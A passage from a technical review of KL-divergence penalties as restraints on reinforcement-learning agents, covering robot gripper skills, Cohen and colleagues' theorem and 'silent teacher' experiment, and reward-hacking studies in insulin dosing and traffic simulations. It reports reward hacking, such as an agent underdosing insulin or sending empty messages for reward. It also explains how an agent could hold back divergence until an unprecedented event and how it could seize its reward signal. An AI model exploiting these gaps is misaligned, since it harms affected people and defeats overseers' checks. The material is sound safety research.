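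mean = a · exp(−d²/2ℓ²), variance = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²).

The variance is 0 at the demonstration, 0.63 one length scale away, and 0.98 two length scales away, where the mean has shrunk to 14% of the demonstrated action. Far from the data, both the mean and the variance return to values the designer chose in advance.

But the length scale determines what counts as far. Rudner and colleagues fit the kernel's settings to the demonstrations. The gripper's overhang feature was 0 in every demonstration, so that fit could not determine a separate length scale for it. If that scale is 1, the standard deviation at the edge is about 0.80, and a gap of 0.3 adds 0.07 nats. If it is 10, the standard deviation is 0.10 and the same gap adds 4.5 nats. A Gaussian process makes the assumption about unfamiliar inputs explicit, but a person still has to choose that assumption. The same is true when the planner sends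 a new kind of command, because commands are also inputs to the skill.

### Walkers and a door

To test the effect of variance alone, Rudner and colleagues gave simulated walking robots a reference whose mean actions earned 60% of the best possible return, and fixed its variance at 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. A gap of 0.3 from the reference's mean in one action component adds 4.5, 9 or 45 nats to the divergence, respectively. As the variance fell, the divergence and the gradients exploded, and the agent's return stalled or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

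The variance was the same in every state, so cutting it by a factor of ten multiplied the effect of any gap in the means by ten everywhere, much as raising α would. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a small variance, but it doesn't test a variance that is small only in unfamiliar states.

In the door task, a robot hand must unlatch a door and pull its handle, and it gets a reward only for success. The reference policy came from 25 human demonstrations of 200 steps each. Rudner and colleagues gave every version of the reference the same mean actions, taken from the Gaussian process, and varied only how they computed the variance. With variances from neural networks, the agent reached a success rate of at most about 20% and then got worse, whereas with the Gaussian-process variance it reached nearly 100%.

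The shared mean actions alone open the door about 80% of the time. If the neural-network variances had only held the agent close to those actions, its success rate should have ended near 80%. It ended at 20% or below, which suggests that the penalty disrupted training instead of restraining the agent. So a designer can't count on a very strong penalty in unfamiliar states even to keep the skill where it was.

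### Repairs that did not work

Setting a minimum variance isn't enough to fix this. The neural references in these experiments already had a minimum of about 0.01, and the door agent still failed. A minimum prevents overflow, but at a variance of 0.01, a gap of 0.3 still adds 4.5 nats per component, and the variance still doesn't rise where the reference's predictions are unreliable.

Rudner and colleagues tried several other repairs:

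- Rewarding the reference for randomness during cloning only partly prevented the collapse. The variance stayed higher near the demonstrations than away from them, with isolated islands of high variance elsewhere.
- Penalising large weights left the same pattern, and too strong a penalty made the network fit the demonstrations badly.
- An ensemble, which combines several separately trained networks and counts their disagreement as variance, collapsed in some unfamiliar regions and not in others.
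- A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so its gradient grows with 1/σ₀ instead of 1/σ₀². It helped slightly on one walking robot, but the hand learned nothing useful on either of its two tasks.

On a running robot with 15 demonstrations, however, ensembles were competitive with the Gaussian process and beat earlier methods. The Gaussian process had a larger advantage when the robot had only one demonstration, which favours it for a skill whose planner has moved into a region with very little data.

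The Gaussian process also takes more computation. With 1,000 demonstrated steps, a round of training took 16 seconds instead of 12, and with 15,000 it took 47. The robots and the hand received compact descriptions of their state rather than camera images, and Rudner and colleagues leave reference policies for images to future research.

### Loosening against restraining

The Gaussian process helped the hand by weakening the penalty in unfamiliar states. Its variance is large there, so the agent can move away from the reference mean with little penalty and find something better. This is sensible for task performance, since the reference mean is a guess in those states. But if a designer wants a grip limit to hold wherever the planner takes the arm, the Gaussian process removes that restraint in the states the demonstrations did not cover.

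The two-weight gripper gives a numerical example. As before, a hard grip at the edge earns half a unit more than a gentle one. The table shows the best policy under the penalty for three references: the original, one that favors neither grip, and one that favors a hard grip because of an unlucky starting weight.

| Reference at the edge | Gentle grips, λ = 0.1 | Gentle grips, λ = 1 | Gentle grips, λ = 10 |
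|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle 88% of the time | 5% | 82% | 88% |
| Gentle 50% of the time | 0.7% | 38% | 49% |
| Gentle 12% of the time | 0.1% | 8% | 11% |

With the undecided reference, no value of λ can produce gentle grips more than half the time. A strong penalty would push a perfectly gentle skill towards gripping hard on half the tiles. Similarly, in the Gaussian case, if the reference has a standard deviation of 1 and the skill has 0.1, the difference in spread alone adds about 1.8 nats, so the penalty pushes the skill to act more randomly.

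The feedback argument also applies again when the reference is undecided, although it did not apply to a visited-state penalty when the reference was equally confident on both routes. At λ = 1, the skill now grips hard 62% of the time at the edge and 18% in the middle. Hard grips then earn the planner about 0.31 per grasp at the edge and 0.09 in the middle, which creates an incentive to choose the edge. Subtracting the penalty from the planner's reward barely helps, because it lowers these figures only to 0.28 and 0.07.

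This is not a fault in the calibration, because the reference variance measures how uncertain we are, given these demonstrations, about what the demonstrator would do here. The grip limit is the engineers' decision about what the arm may do. They can be certain that they want a gentle grip on a tile even if the demonstrations provide no evidence about tiles.

### Newer references and where they lead the agent

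Later work has mostly pursued the loosening side. Watson and colleagues designed a network, HetStat, that approximates a Gaussian process by means of a wide final layer with a periodic activation function. Away from the demonstrations, its output returns to a chosen prior, in their case a uniform distribution over actions. They use it as a KL reference and also build a reward from it:

r(s, a) = α ln( π₀(a | s) / p(a | s) ),

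where p is the uniform prior. The reward is positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in the same states, and zero for any action in an unfamiliar state. The agent is free to do anything in an unfamiliar state, but it earns more by going back to familiar ones.

Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, applied this to pi-0.5, a large vision-language-action model. They froze pi-0.5, trained a smaller HetStat policy beside it, and had the robot carry out the average of the two models' actions. Across six simulated tasks, their method was the only one that never fell below the original model's performance. Success at threading rose from 14% to 92%, while success at a long assembly task hardly improved. A comparison agent with the same HetStat policy and the same pretraining did much worse, but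 it lacked both the learned reward and the KL penalty, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Drawing the agent back to familiar states would suit a designer who wants the skill restrained, as long as the task can be done there, but the tile task can't. With α = 1, the formula gives the gripper 0.57 for a gentle grip in the middle of the table, −1.43 for a hard grip there, and 0 for either grip at the edge. If a task reward adds more than 0.57 for a hard grip, the best choice is a hard grip at the edge, because the formula penalizes a hard grip only where the demonstrations show a gentle one.

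*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong et al., 2025) addresses states with a few demonstrations, where ordinary cloning can assign too much probability to the actions it has seen. If a table-edge state occurs once, with a gentle grip, counting frequencies gives a gentle grip probability 1. The paper's method instead models the range of demonstrator behaviour that would fit the data. With two possible actions and a uniform prior, averaging over that range gives a gentle grip probability 2/3 after one gentle grip and 99% after a hundred.

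If the frequency count were the reference, the penalty for any hard grip would be infinite, whereas with the 2/3 estimate the penalty for always gripping hard would be about 1.1 nats. Wagenmaker and colleagues use their policy as a starting point for reinforcement learning, and its wider choice of actions makes learning more efficient without reducing initial performance. But a gripper that starts from the 2/3 estimate would grip hard at the edge a third of the time before any fine-tuning.

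For large robot models, even measuring the uncertainty is difficult. Many generate an action by refining random noise over many small steps. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of variance collapse in BayesDiff, an existing uncertainty estimator for such models. If the weights are slightly wrong, they push the action in a similar direction at every step, so the errors accumulate. BayesDiff treats the errors at different steps as independent, so they largely cancel in its estimate. If each of T steps contributes 1/T times an error of variance v, the total variance is v when the error is the same at every step and v/T when the errors are independent.

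In a small test with 100 steps, BayesDiff's variance estimate was 1/46 of the correct value, while their own estimator came within 1%. They use their estimator to detect failures and choose demonstrations for further training, but don't build a KL reference from it. Keeping the measure of unfamiliarity separate from the penalty helps a designer who needs to keep a limit in place, because a high reading doesn't have to weaken the penalty.

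### Different spreads for movement and force

Part of the conflict comes from treating all components of the action the same way. At the table edge, the arm may need new movements, while the engineers want to keep the old limit on force. If the reference policy models the action components as independent Gaussians, the divergence from it is a sum over components, and the reference can behave differently for each component away from the data.

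In unfamiliar states, a designer could let the reference policy's standard deviation return to 1.0 for movement but keep it at 0.1 for grip force, centered on a gentle force the designer chooses. A gap of 0.3 from the reference mean would then add 0.045 nats to the penalty for movement and 4.5 nats for grip force. Existing methods can do some of this. A Gaussian process lets the designer choose the prior mean and variance, and *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) describes a neural network whose variance returns to a preset value far from the training data.

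None of the studies above tests a split reference like this, and none trains a planner. Such a reference would work only for limits that can be expressed in terms of particular action components, such as a limit on grip force. "Don't damage the tile" is harder to express that way, since the safe force may depend on the tile and on how far it overhangs. The force limit would also still be a penalty, so a large enough reward could outweigh it.

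## A language model playing a teacher: small KL, large change in behaviour

The door-opening hand failed because its reference policy was overconfident in states the demonstrations never covered. A reference that is properly uncertain in those states has a different weakness, because it must give some probability to actions its demonstrators would never take, and reinforcement learning can train the agent to take those actions repeatedly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024; conference version Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that the total KL divergence this requires can be small, however long the agent continues, and shows a related effect in a language model.

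### Three policies and a coin

The argument involves three policies. The trusted policy, which might be a group of people, produced the demonstrations. The designers only need to trust it to avoid the particular outcomes they fear. The reference policy is a model that imitates the trusted policy. The optimised policy is trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the reference policy.

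The designers want the optimised policy to stay close to the trusted human one. They can't compute people's action probabilities, so the penalty measures divergence from the reference policy, which imitates the trusted one. Good imitation makes KL(trusted ‖ reference) small, and the penalty makes KL(optimised ‖ reference) small. This doesn't guarantee that the optimised policy is close to the trusted one, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other.

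Cohen and colleagues use a coin example to prove that a policy can stay close to an imitator of a trusted policy without staying close to the trusted policy itself. Suppose the trusted policy always shows tails, and the imitator has learned to show heads 1% of the time. KL(trusted ‖ imitator) is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. If the optimised policy is identical to the imitator, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but KL(optimised ‖ trusted) is infinite because the optimised policy sometimes shows heads and the trusted policy never does.

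Reinforcement learning can also increase that 1%. A policy that always shows heads has a divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the imitator. In general, under a limit of B nats, a policy can guarantee any outcome that the reference produces with probability at least e^(−B). That includes outcomes as rare as 1 in 22,000 for 10 nats and 1 in 485 million for 20 nats.

### Why one unprecedented event can make a switch cheap

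The theorem that Cohen and colleagues call "Little constraint in novel situations" concerns an imitator that learns by Bayesian inference. It runs as follows.

1. The imitator holds many candidate rules for how the demonstrator behaves, each with a weight, and predicts the next action by averaging their predictions. After each action, it multiplies every rule's weight by the probability the rule gave that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
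2. Take an event E that has never happened and some behaviour X. Every candidate rule has a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts X from then on. An open-minded imitator includes the twins, at a lower weight because they take longer to describe.
3. Until E happens, a rule and its twin give the same probability to every recorded action. The data therefore multiply both weights by the same factor, and their ratio never changes.
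4. When E happens, the twins together hold some share w of the total weight. From then on, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least w times the probability that X gives it.
5. For a policy that follows X, the ratio of its probability to the imitator's is therefore at most 1/w for the entire sequence, so

KL(X ‖ reference) = Σ X(a) ln( X(a) / reference(a) ) ≤ ln(1/w),

where a is the whole sequence of actions after E. If w is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the bound is 20 × ln 2, or about 14 nats. It's the same for ten actions as for ten million.

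The total divergence levels off because the imitator updates its weights on the agent's own actions. Suppose X is a hard grip at every step, and the other rules predict a hard grip half the time. The first few hard grips add about 0.69 nats each, but each one doubles the odds the imitator gives to X. After 20 hard grips the odds are even, and the total divergence is about 13.2 nats. Any further hard grips, however many, add less than 0.7 nats in total.

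A per-step average hides such a switch. Fourteen nats averages out to 0.014 nats per step over 1,000 steps and 0.000014 over a million.

To say how large w is, Cohen and colleagues use algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of something by the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Their imitator is an idealised one called Solomonoff induction. It considers every rule a computer could follow and starts each program with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. The behaviour X is a search for a policy whose expected reward exceeds some value v, which can be anything below the best achievable, followed by that policy. A program for the twin needs at most this many extra bits:

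Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

K(U) is the complexity of the reward function and K(E) that of the event. The third term is the complexity of a number that tells the search when to stop: v times the probability ξ that the imitator's model gives to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for the search, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements, which Cohen and colleagues call small. The share w is then more than 2^(−Δ), so the total divergence is below Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. (The preprint's statement of the theorem divides Δ by log 2, which with natural logarithms gives a bound about twice as large as the proof supports. It's still true, only looser.)

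The plan that X finds may be elaborate, but it can be described briefly as "maximise this reward after E", so the theorem matters most for a reward that designers don't want an agent to maximise. Cohen and colleagues worry mainly about agents that could get near-maximal reward only by taking control of the reward signal from people. For such agents, the theorem implies that a KL limit must be tight over their whole lifetime to rule out that takeover.

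It doesn't give a number for any real system. The 20 bits above are an illustration, and a program that searches for good policies might need far more. At 1,000 bits the bound would be 693 nats, and a total limit of 20 nats might well prevent the switch.

More demonstrations help only by covering more of the simple events, so that the simplest event that has not yet happened takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of this event grows extremely slowly, more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, "the agent takes its billionth action" takes very few bits to describe, yet it is unprecedented until it happens. They see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

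An agent can also save its divergence budget for E. The total divergence is the divergence before E plus the expected divergence after it, so an agent that copies the reference exactly until E still has its whole budget left. Anyone monitoring the divergence would see zero until E.

KL still has advantages over other measures such as total variation distance, which measures how much probability a policy has moved from some outcomes to others. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets an agent give a 1% probability to a disastrous action that the reference never takes, whereas any finite KL limit keeps that probability at zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself.

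### The silent teacher

To test whether a real imitator behaves like this, Cohen and colleagues set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines. The agent wrote the teacher's lines, and its reference policy was the same base model. After each student reply, a second model rated how positive the reply sounded between 0 and 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens, which are words or parts of words.

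The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty per token. The agent either found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty or, when the penalty was larger, learned nothing. So they built a policy network with a limit on its total KL divergence from the base model. At each token, the network chooses a fraction of its remaining KL budget to use, then mixes its own preferred distribution with the base model's so that the result diverges from the base model by that amount. The log ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the chosen token is then subtracted from the budget. The total budget rose gradually from zero during the first half of training, to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

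With 20 nats of KL, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student sent empty replies. An empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5, and it uses so few tokens that many more replies fit into an episode. For example, 30 empty exchanges of 8 tokens each would earn 15, while five cheerful exchanges of 50 tokens each could earn at most 5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty exchanges.

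Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty lines from the teacher, the base model predicted another, so staying silent added very little divergence. A limit of 10 nats was too low for the agent to make the change of spacing or stay silent reliably, but it still used almost all of the 10 nats to move in that direction.

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Despite the lower average, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the transcript came after the switch. An agent with 20 nats over 512 tokens has the same average as one with 10 nats over 256 tokens, about 0.04 nats per token, but only the larger budget is enough to force lasting silence. Cohen and colleagues advise people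 who fine-tune language models to think about total divergence instead of divergence per token.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, also compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher with the smaller budget, and it preferred the unmodified base model to both trained teachers.

| Question | 20 nats against base | 10 nats against base | 20 nats against 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
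| Which teacher is better? | 11.3% to 88.7% | 15.3% to 84.7% | 17.7% to 82.3% |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 4.0% to 96.0% | 29.0% to 71.0% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points, but the differences between the budgets are less certain than this because each budget had only three usable runs. Cohen and colleagues ran a fourth agent at 10 nats but discarded it because it learned to get much less reward than the others.

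### How well the experiment supports the theorem

The experiment clearly shows that a small total divergence can produce a lasting change in behaviour. It is less clear whether it also shows a gap between the base model and the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues argue that fewer than one in 22,000 conversations in a training set would have a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If so, the agent is more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the data, although it is within 10 nats of the base model. Such silence seems likely to be that rare among real teachers, but nobody counted. Text collected from the web also includes broken transcripts with missing lines, and the base model learned to imitate those too.

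The theory depends on four claims:

- An imitator has to give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take.
- Reinforcement learning can exploit that probability.
- Policies that come close to the maximum reward are simple to describe.
- An imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour, above all in new situations.

Cohen and colleagues consider the third claim untested, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how much reward it earns. They say both the base model and the training were too weak to show the full failure. The experiment also doesn't compare familiar situations with unprecedented ones, so it tests whether behaviour can switch with a small KL divergence, but not whether novelty makes the required divergence smaller.

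The largest gap is between real networks and Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalises very careful and open-minded reasoning, so people who build increasingly careful learners should worry about a problem in it. That argument is reasonable for future language models, but it applies less to small cloned robot policies, which can be overconfident in new states instead of open-minded, as with the door-opening hand.

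In an online discussion of the paper, one reply questioned whether imitation really generalises less well than reward, arguing that an agent that can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another participant answered that rewards generalise further, because it makes sense to reward someone for winning at chess or curing malaria even if the person giving the reward would not have taken the same steps. The two views lead to different expectations for the gripper. The reward for a binned tile applies at the table edge exactly as it does elsewhere, but the demonstrations don't show how hard the engineers would have gripped there.

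Another suggestion was to penalise strangeness at several scales, for example by comparing summaries of whole conversations as well as single tokens. A summary such as "the teacher never speaks" would stand out. But the comparison would still need a reference for what summaries should look like, and a model trained on summaries would face the same problem in new situations.

### How language-model training applies the penalty

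The abstract of the 2025 version by Cohen and colleagues describes all current cutting-edge language models as agents with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive base policy. Practice has since become more mixed. Much recent work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to mathematics problems. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes the penalty as a common addition in such training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the dominant algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), includes the penalty, but that some researchers argued in 2025 for dropping it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

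When training keeps a penalty, the code often applies a different one from the penalty in the formula. Computing the exact divergence requires summing over every possible answer, so programmers estimate it from sampled tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares two common estimators. If r is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the trained model's, K1 is −ln r and K3 is r − 1 − ln r. Both give the right divergence on average, and K3 is less noisy. Programmers can subtract either one from the reward or add it to the loss that the training software differentiates.

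| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Behaviour in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Incorrect | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | Incorrect | Stable |

The slopes from the gripper's Fisher calculation show why K1 has no average effect in the loss. The slope is 1 − p for a gentle grip, which has probability p, and −p for a hard one, so the average is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. The logged divergence would be positive, but on average the penalty would not push the weights in any direction.

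K3 in the loss does pull the model back, but not with the gradient of the intended KL(π ‖ π₀). Expanding the gradient that Shah and colleagues give for K3 shows that, at each visited token, it equals the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the order kickstarting uses. The two orders give nearly the same pull for small changes but can differ a lot after a large one, and the incorrect gradient can be the stronger of the two. When the gripper's weighted sum has fallen from 2 to −3, the incorrect gradient pulls on it with a strength of 0.83, compared with 0.23 for the intended one.

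The gradient also leaves out how each token affects the divergence at later tokens. Training therefore does not directly discourage the model from entering contexts where strong divergence will follow, and the same is true of Skill-Critic's planner.

Shah and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion weights on 7,500 mathematics problems. The correct gradient gave better results than the incorrect ones on mathematics and other tasks. When separate machines generate answers and update weights, the model is commonly trained on samples from an older version of itself. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty can stabilise this kind of training, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that all the sample-based estimators it compares become biased on such samples.

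These are implementation problems, and a programmer can fix most of them. But correcting the gradient would not have kept the teacher talking, because Cohen and colleagues already enforced the budget exactly. That failure depends more on how a system adds up the divergence. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes how GRPO estimates its penalty token by token. If a system then averages the penalty over an answer, a one-off switch of 14 nats adds 0.14 nats to the average in an answer of 100 tokens, but only 0.0014 in one of 10,000. Such a penalty therefore discourages an early switch less when the model reasons for longer.

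### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference policy with a pessimistic one. A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its candidate models, so it gives some probability to any action that at least one of them does. The pessimistic imitator keeps only the plausible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a set fraction α of the combined weight of all the models ranked as high or higher.

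Suppose two equally likely models of the demonstrator remain. Both predict a gentle grip on blocks, but at the table edge one predicts a gentle grip every time, while the other predicts a gentle grip 30% of the time and a hard one 70%. A Bayesian imitator averages the two models and grips hard at the edge with probability 0.35, so a skill that always grips hard there has a divergence from it of only 1.05 nats per grasp. The pessimistic imitator grips gently there with probability 0.3 and never grips hard. With the remaining probability of 0.7, it does nothing and asks a person for help. A skill with any finite divergence from the pessimistic imitator can never grip hard at the edge.

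If the true model of the demonstrator is among the plausible models, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second. If α is less than δ times the true model's initial weight, the true model stays among the plausible models forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

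The true model's starting weight limits how large α can be. If that weight was one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% risk of losing the true model, α has to be below 10⁻⁸. The imitator then has to keep a great many unlikely models, and will ask for help wherever any two of them disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved earlier that the cubes of the help probabilities have a finite sum over infinite time, so requests become rare, but they needn't stop. If the probability of a request at step t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be about 2.6, and the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the underlying work, suggests that much tighter bounds should be possible.

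The main obstacle is that nobody can run the computation the ideal version requires. Cohen and colleagues say how to approximate it is an open question, so they have not tested it experimentally. An ensemble of networks might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there is strong reason to think it covers all the relevant possibilities. In the robot experiments, ensembles became overconfident in some unfamiliar regions, which supports that caution. Cohen and colleagues also accept that keeping an agent this close to human behaviour limits how far it can surpass people.

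Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead make the agent itself averse to novelty. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent assigns some probability to a very large negative reward, −L. After a long run of high rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and possibly a great deal to lose. If it normally earns 0.9 and L is 1,000, a scheme that would otherwise earn 1.0 isn't worth a 0.1% chance of receiving −L. When the agent's predicted reward falls below a threshold, a safe mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own optimising policy never triggers a simple event before a mentor has done so. The theorem that a switch in behaviour can add little KL depends on such events. This result, too, is about an ideal Bayesian agent.

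### A planner that can bring about the event

None of these results involves a hierarchy, so extending them from a single agent to a planner with skills is an inference, though a small one. A single agent may have to wait for an unprecedented event, but a planner can cause one by issuing a command that pretraining never contained or by having the arm push a tile over the edge. The planner can therefore choose when the skill incurs little penalty for departing from its pretraining. If the planner's objective leaves out the skill's divergence, as in Skill-Critic, the planner incurs no penalty for causing the event beyond any penalty on its own choice of commands.

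A reference model that spreads its probability over many behaviours gives the planner the same incentive as the reference that was uncertain at the table edge. Ordinary training is enough to make the planner follow that incentive, without any intent on its part.

The total KL divergence from switching to hard grips depends on whether the reference takes earlier grips into account. The original gripper's reference grips hard at the edge 12% of the time. This could be because the demonstrator has an independent 12% chance of gripping hard on each tile, or because there is a 12% chance that the demonstrator always grips hard at the edge. A single hard grip has a divergence of 2.1 nats in both cases. For 100 hard grips in a row, the total is 213 nats in the first case and still 2.1 in the second, provided the reference updates on the earlier grips.

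Most of the skills in the robot studies read only the current state and command. Their references can't adjust to a run of hard grips, so the penalty recurs with each grip instead of applying only once. A one-off penalty is a greater concern for skills built on language models or on robot models that take their own recent actions as input. A designer could withhold the fine-tuned skill's earlier actions from the reference, so that every hard grip is penalised again. But Salter and colleagues found that a reference with less history imitates its demonstrator less accurately, so this protection might make the reference worse.

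A limit on the total divergence per episode also restrains the planner more than a target for the average per step, like Skill-Critic's. With a target of 0.1 nats per step, a planner that controls how long each skill runs could offset a 14-nat switch at the edge of the table with 140 steps of ordinary behaviour in the middle.

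## Insulin dosing and other simulations: similar actions, different states

An action penalty compares the agent's actions with the reference policy's in the states the agent reaches, but it adds nothing for reaching an unusual state. A visitation penalty applies to changes in the distribution of visited states, so the agent loses reward for spending time where the reference policy rarely went. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) compared the two in five simulated tasks, each with a single policy and no planner. Visitation penalties did better in four tasks, and in the fifth the two kinds are equivalent.

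### How small changes in action add up

Suppose the reference policy takes some action once in 100,000 steps and the fine-tuned policy takes it once in 100. The divergence is only 0.059 nats per step. But within 100 steps, the fine-tuned policy has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of taking the action at least once, compared with 0.1% for the reference. If the action can't be undone, like pushing a tile off the table, the agent spends the rest of the episode in states the reference almost never reached. If it copied the reference exactly from then on, the action penalty in those states would be zero.

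Small changes can also build up without any single unusual action. In an invented example, the reference policy's insulin doses have a standard deviation of 0.1 units, and a new policy gives 0.05 units less on average at every step. The divergence in actions is 0.125 nats per step. The missing insulin raises blood glucose by 2 mg/dL per step, and the body removes 2% of the excess per step, so the excess settles at 2 / 0.02 = 100 mg/dL. Random variation in the reference's doses gives its own glucose level a standard deviation of about 20 mg/dL, so the two policies' average glucose levels end up about five standard deviations apart. The divergence between their glucose distributions is then 12.4 nats, about 99 times the per-step divergence in actions.

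The divergence between the states two policies reach at a given step can't exceed the sum of their action divergences up to that step, but in a long episode that sum can be large even when each term is small. According to an earlier version of *Correlated Proxies*, an action limit has to be 1 − γ times as large as a visitation limit to give the same guarantee about reward, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, which Laidlaw and colleagues used in four of their tasks, the action limit must be a hundredth of the visitation limit, which may leave the agent too little room to improve.

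They also prove that switching to another measure of action divergence doesn't help. The result covers a broad family of measures, including KL, with any increasing function applied to the total. The proof uses a good state and a bad state that the agent can't leave. At γ = 0.99, the agent moves from the good state to the bad one with probability 1% per step under the reference policy and 2% under the new one. The action divergence in the good state is 0.004 nats, but the discounted share of time spent there falls by a third. As γ approaches 1, the action divergence shrinks towards zero, while the drop in that share stays at about a third.

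### The insulin task

Laidlaw and colleagues study reward hacking, in which an agent trained on a proxy reward earns less true reward than its reference policy. They require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards can differ in any way.

In the insulin task, the agent sets insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, based on the patient's recent glucose levels and earlier doses. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, while the proxy prioritizes the monetary cost of insulin. The reference policy is a network cloned from a conventional feedback controller that the simulator's designers had tuned. The agent starts as a copy of this network and trains for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps.

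Without a penalty, the agent's true reward fell from −72.6 thousand to −599 thousand, presumably because giving too little insulin is cheap. The researchers then tried an action KL penalty at 14 strengths, from 0.00003 to 0.6, and none beat the reference policy. Weak penalties let the agent harm the patient, and the best result was −73.4 thousand, about where the agent had started. With a KL penalty on visits to states and actions, the agent reached −48.9 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand of an agent trained on the true reward.

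Policies with similar action divergences could therefore have very different effects on the patient. The researchers divided each training run into ten segments and checked whether they could use divergence to identify the segments with reward hacking. In a random pair of segments, one with hacking and one without, the hacking segment had the larger action divergence 79% of the time and the larger visitation divergence 99% of the time. This fits the dosing example, where a small but constant shortfall can do more harm than larger errors that cancel out.

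### Results across the five tasks

The other tasks have similar gaps between the proxy and the true reward:

- **Traffic.** The agent controls some of the cars merging onto a highway. The proxy is average speed and the true reward favours short commutes. A hacking agent stops its car on the ramp, so the highway traffic never has to slow down for merging cars.
- **Pandemic.** The agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
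- **Tomatoes.** The agent waters plants on a small grid. In one square, a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered.
- **Language model.** A model with 1.4 billion weights learns from the scores of a reward model with 70 million weights. A reward model with 8 billion weights provides the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. The rows without a penalty come from the earlier version of the paper.

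| Training | Insulin (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 |
| Action penalty, KL | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
| Action penalty, chi-squared | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 6.24 |
| Visits to states, KL | −58.4 | −1.34 | −10.24 | 7.62 |
| Visits to states, chi-squared | −54.3 | −2.18 | −10.68 | 9.07 |
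| Visits to states and actions, KL | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | 7.32 |
| Visits to states and actions, chi-squared | −47.5 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 |
| True reward, no penalty | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

Visitation penalties did much better than action penalties for insulin and tomatoes, but only slightly better for traffic, where action penalties also worked well. The traffic result for the KL penalty on state visitation is also less reliable than its median suggests, because the standard deviation across runs was 25 thousand, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

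Choosing the best strength requires the true reward, which a designer usually doesn't have. The earlier version of the paper suggests choosing the strength at which the divergence falls most sharply compared with a slightly weaker penalty. With KL visitation penalties, this rule beat the reference policy in three of the four tasks in the table. In the insulin task, the true reward was −159 thousand when the penalty compared visits to states and −182 thousand when it compared visits to states and actions, both more than twice as bad as the reference. With the action penalty, it was even worse, at −460 thousand. A visitation penalty can prevent reward hacking, but a designer who can't measure the true reward may set it too low.

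For the language model, the total action KL over an answer equals the visitation KL, because the state is all the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. A limit on total KL, like the silent teacher's, therefore also limits which transcripts the model reaches. A robot can reach the same state in many ways, so the two quantities differ.

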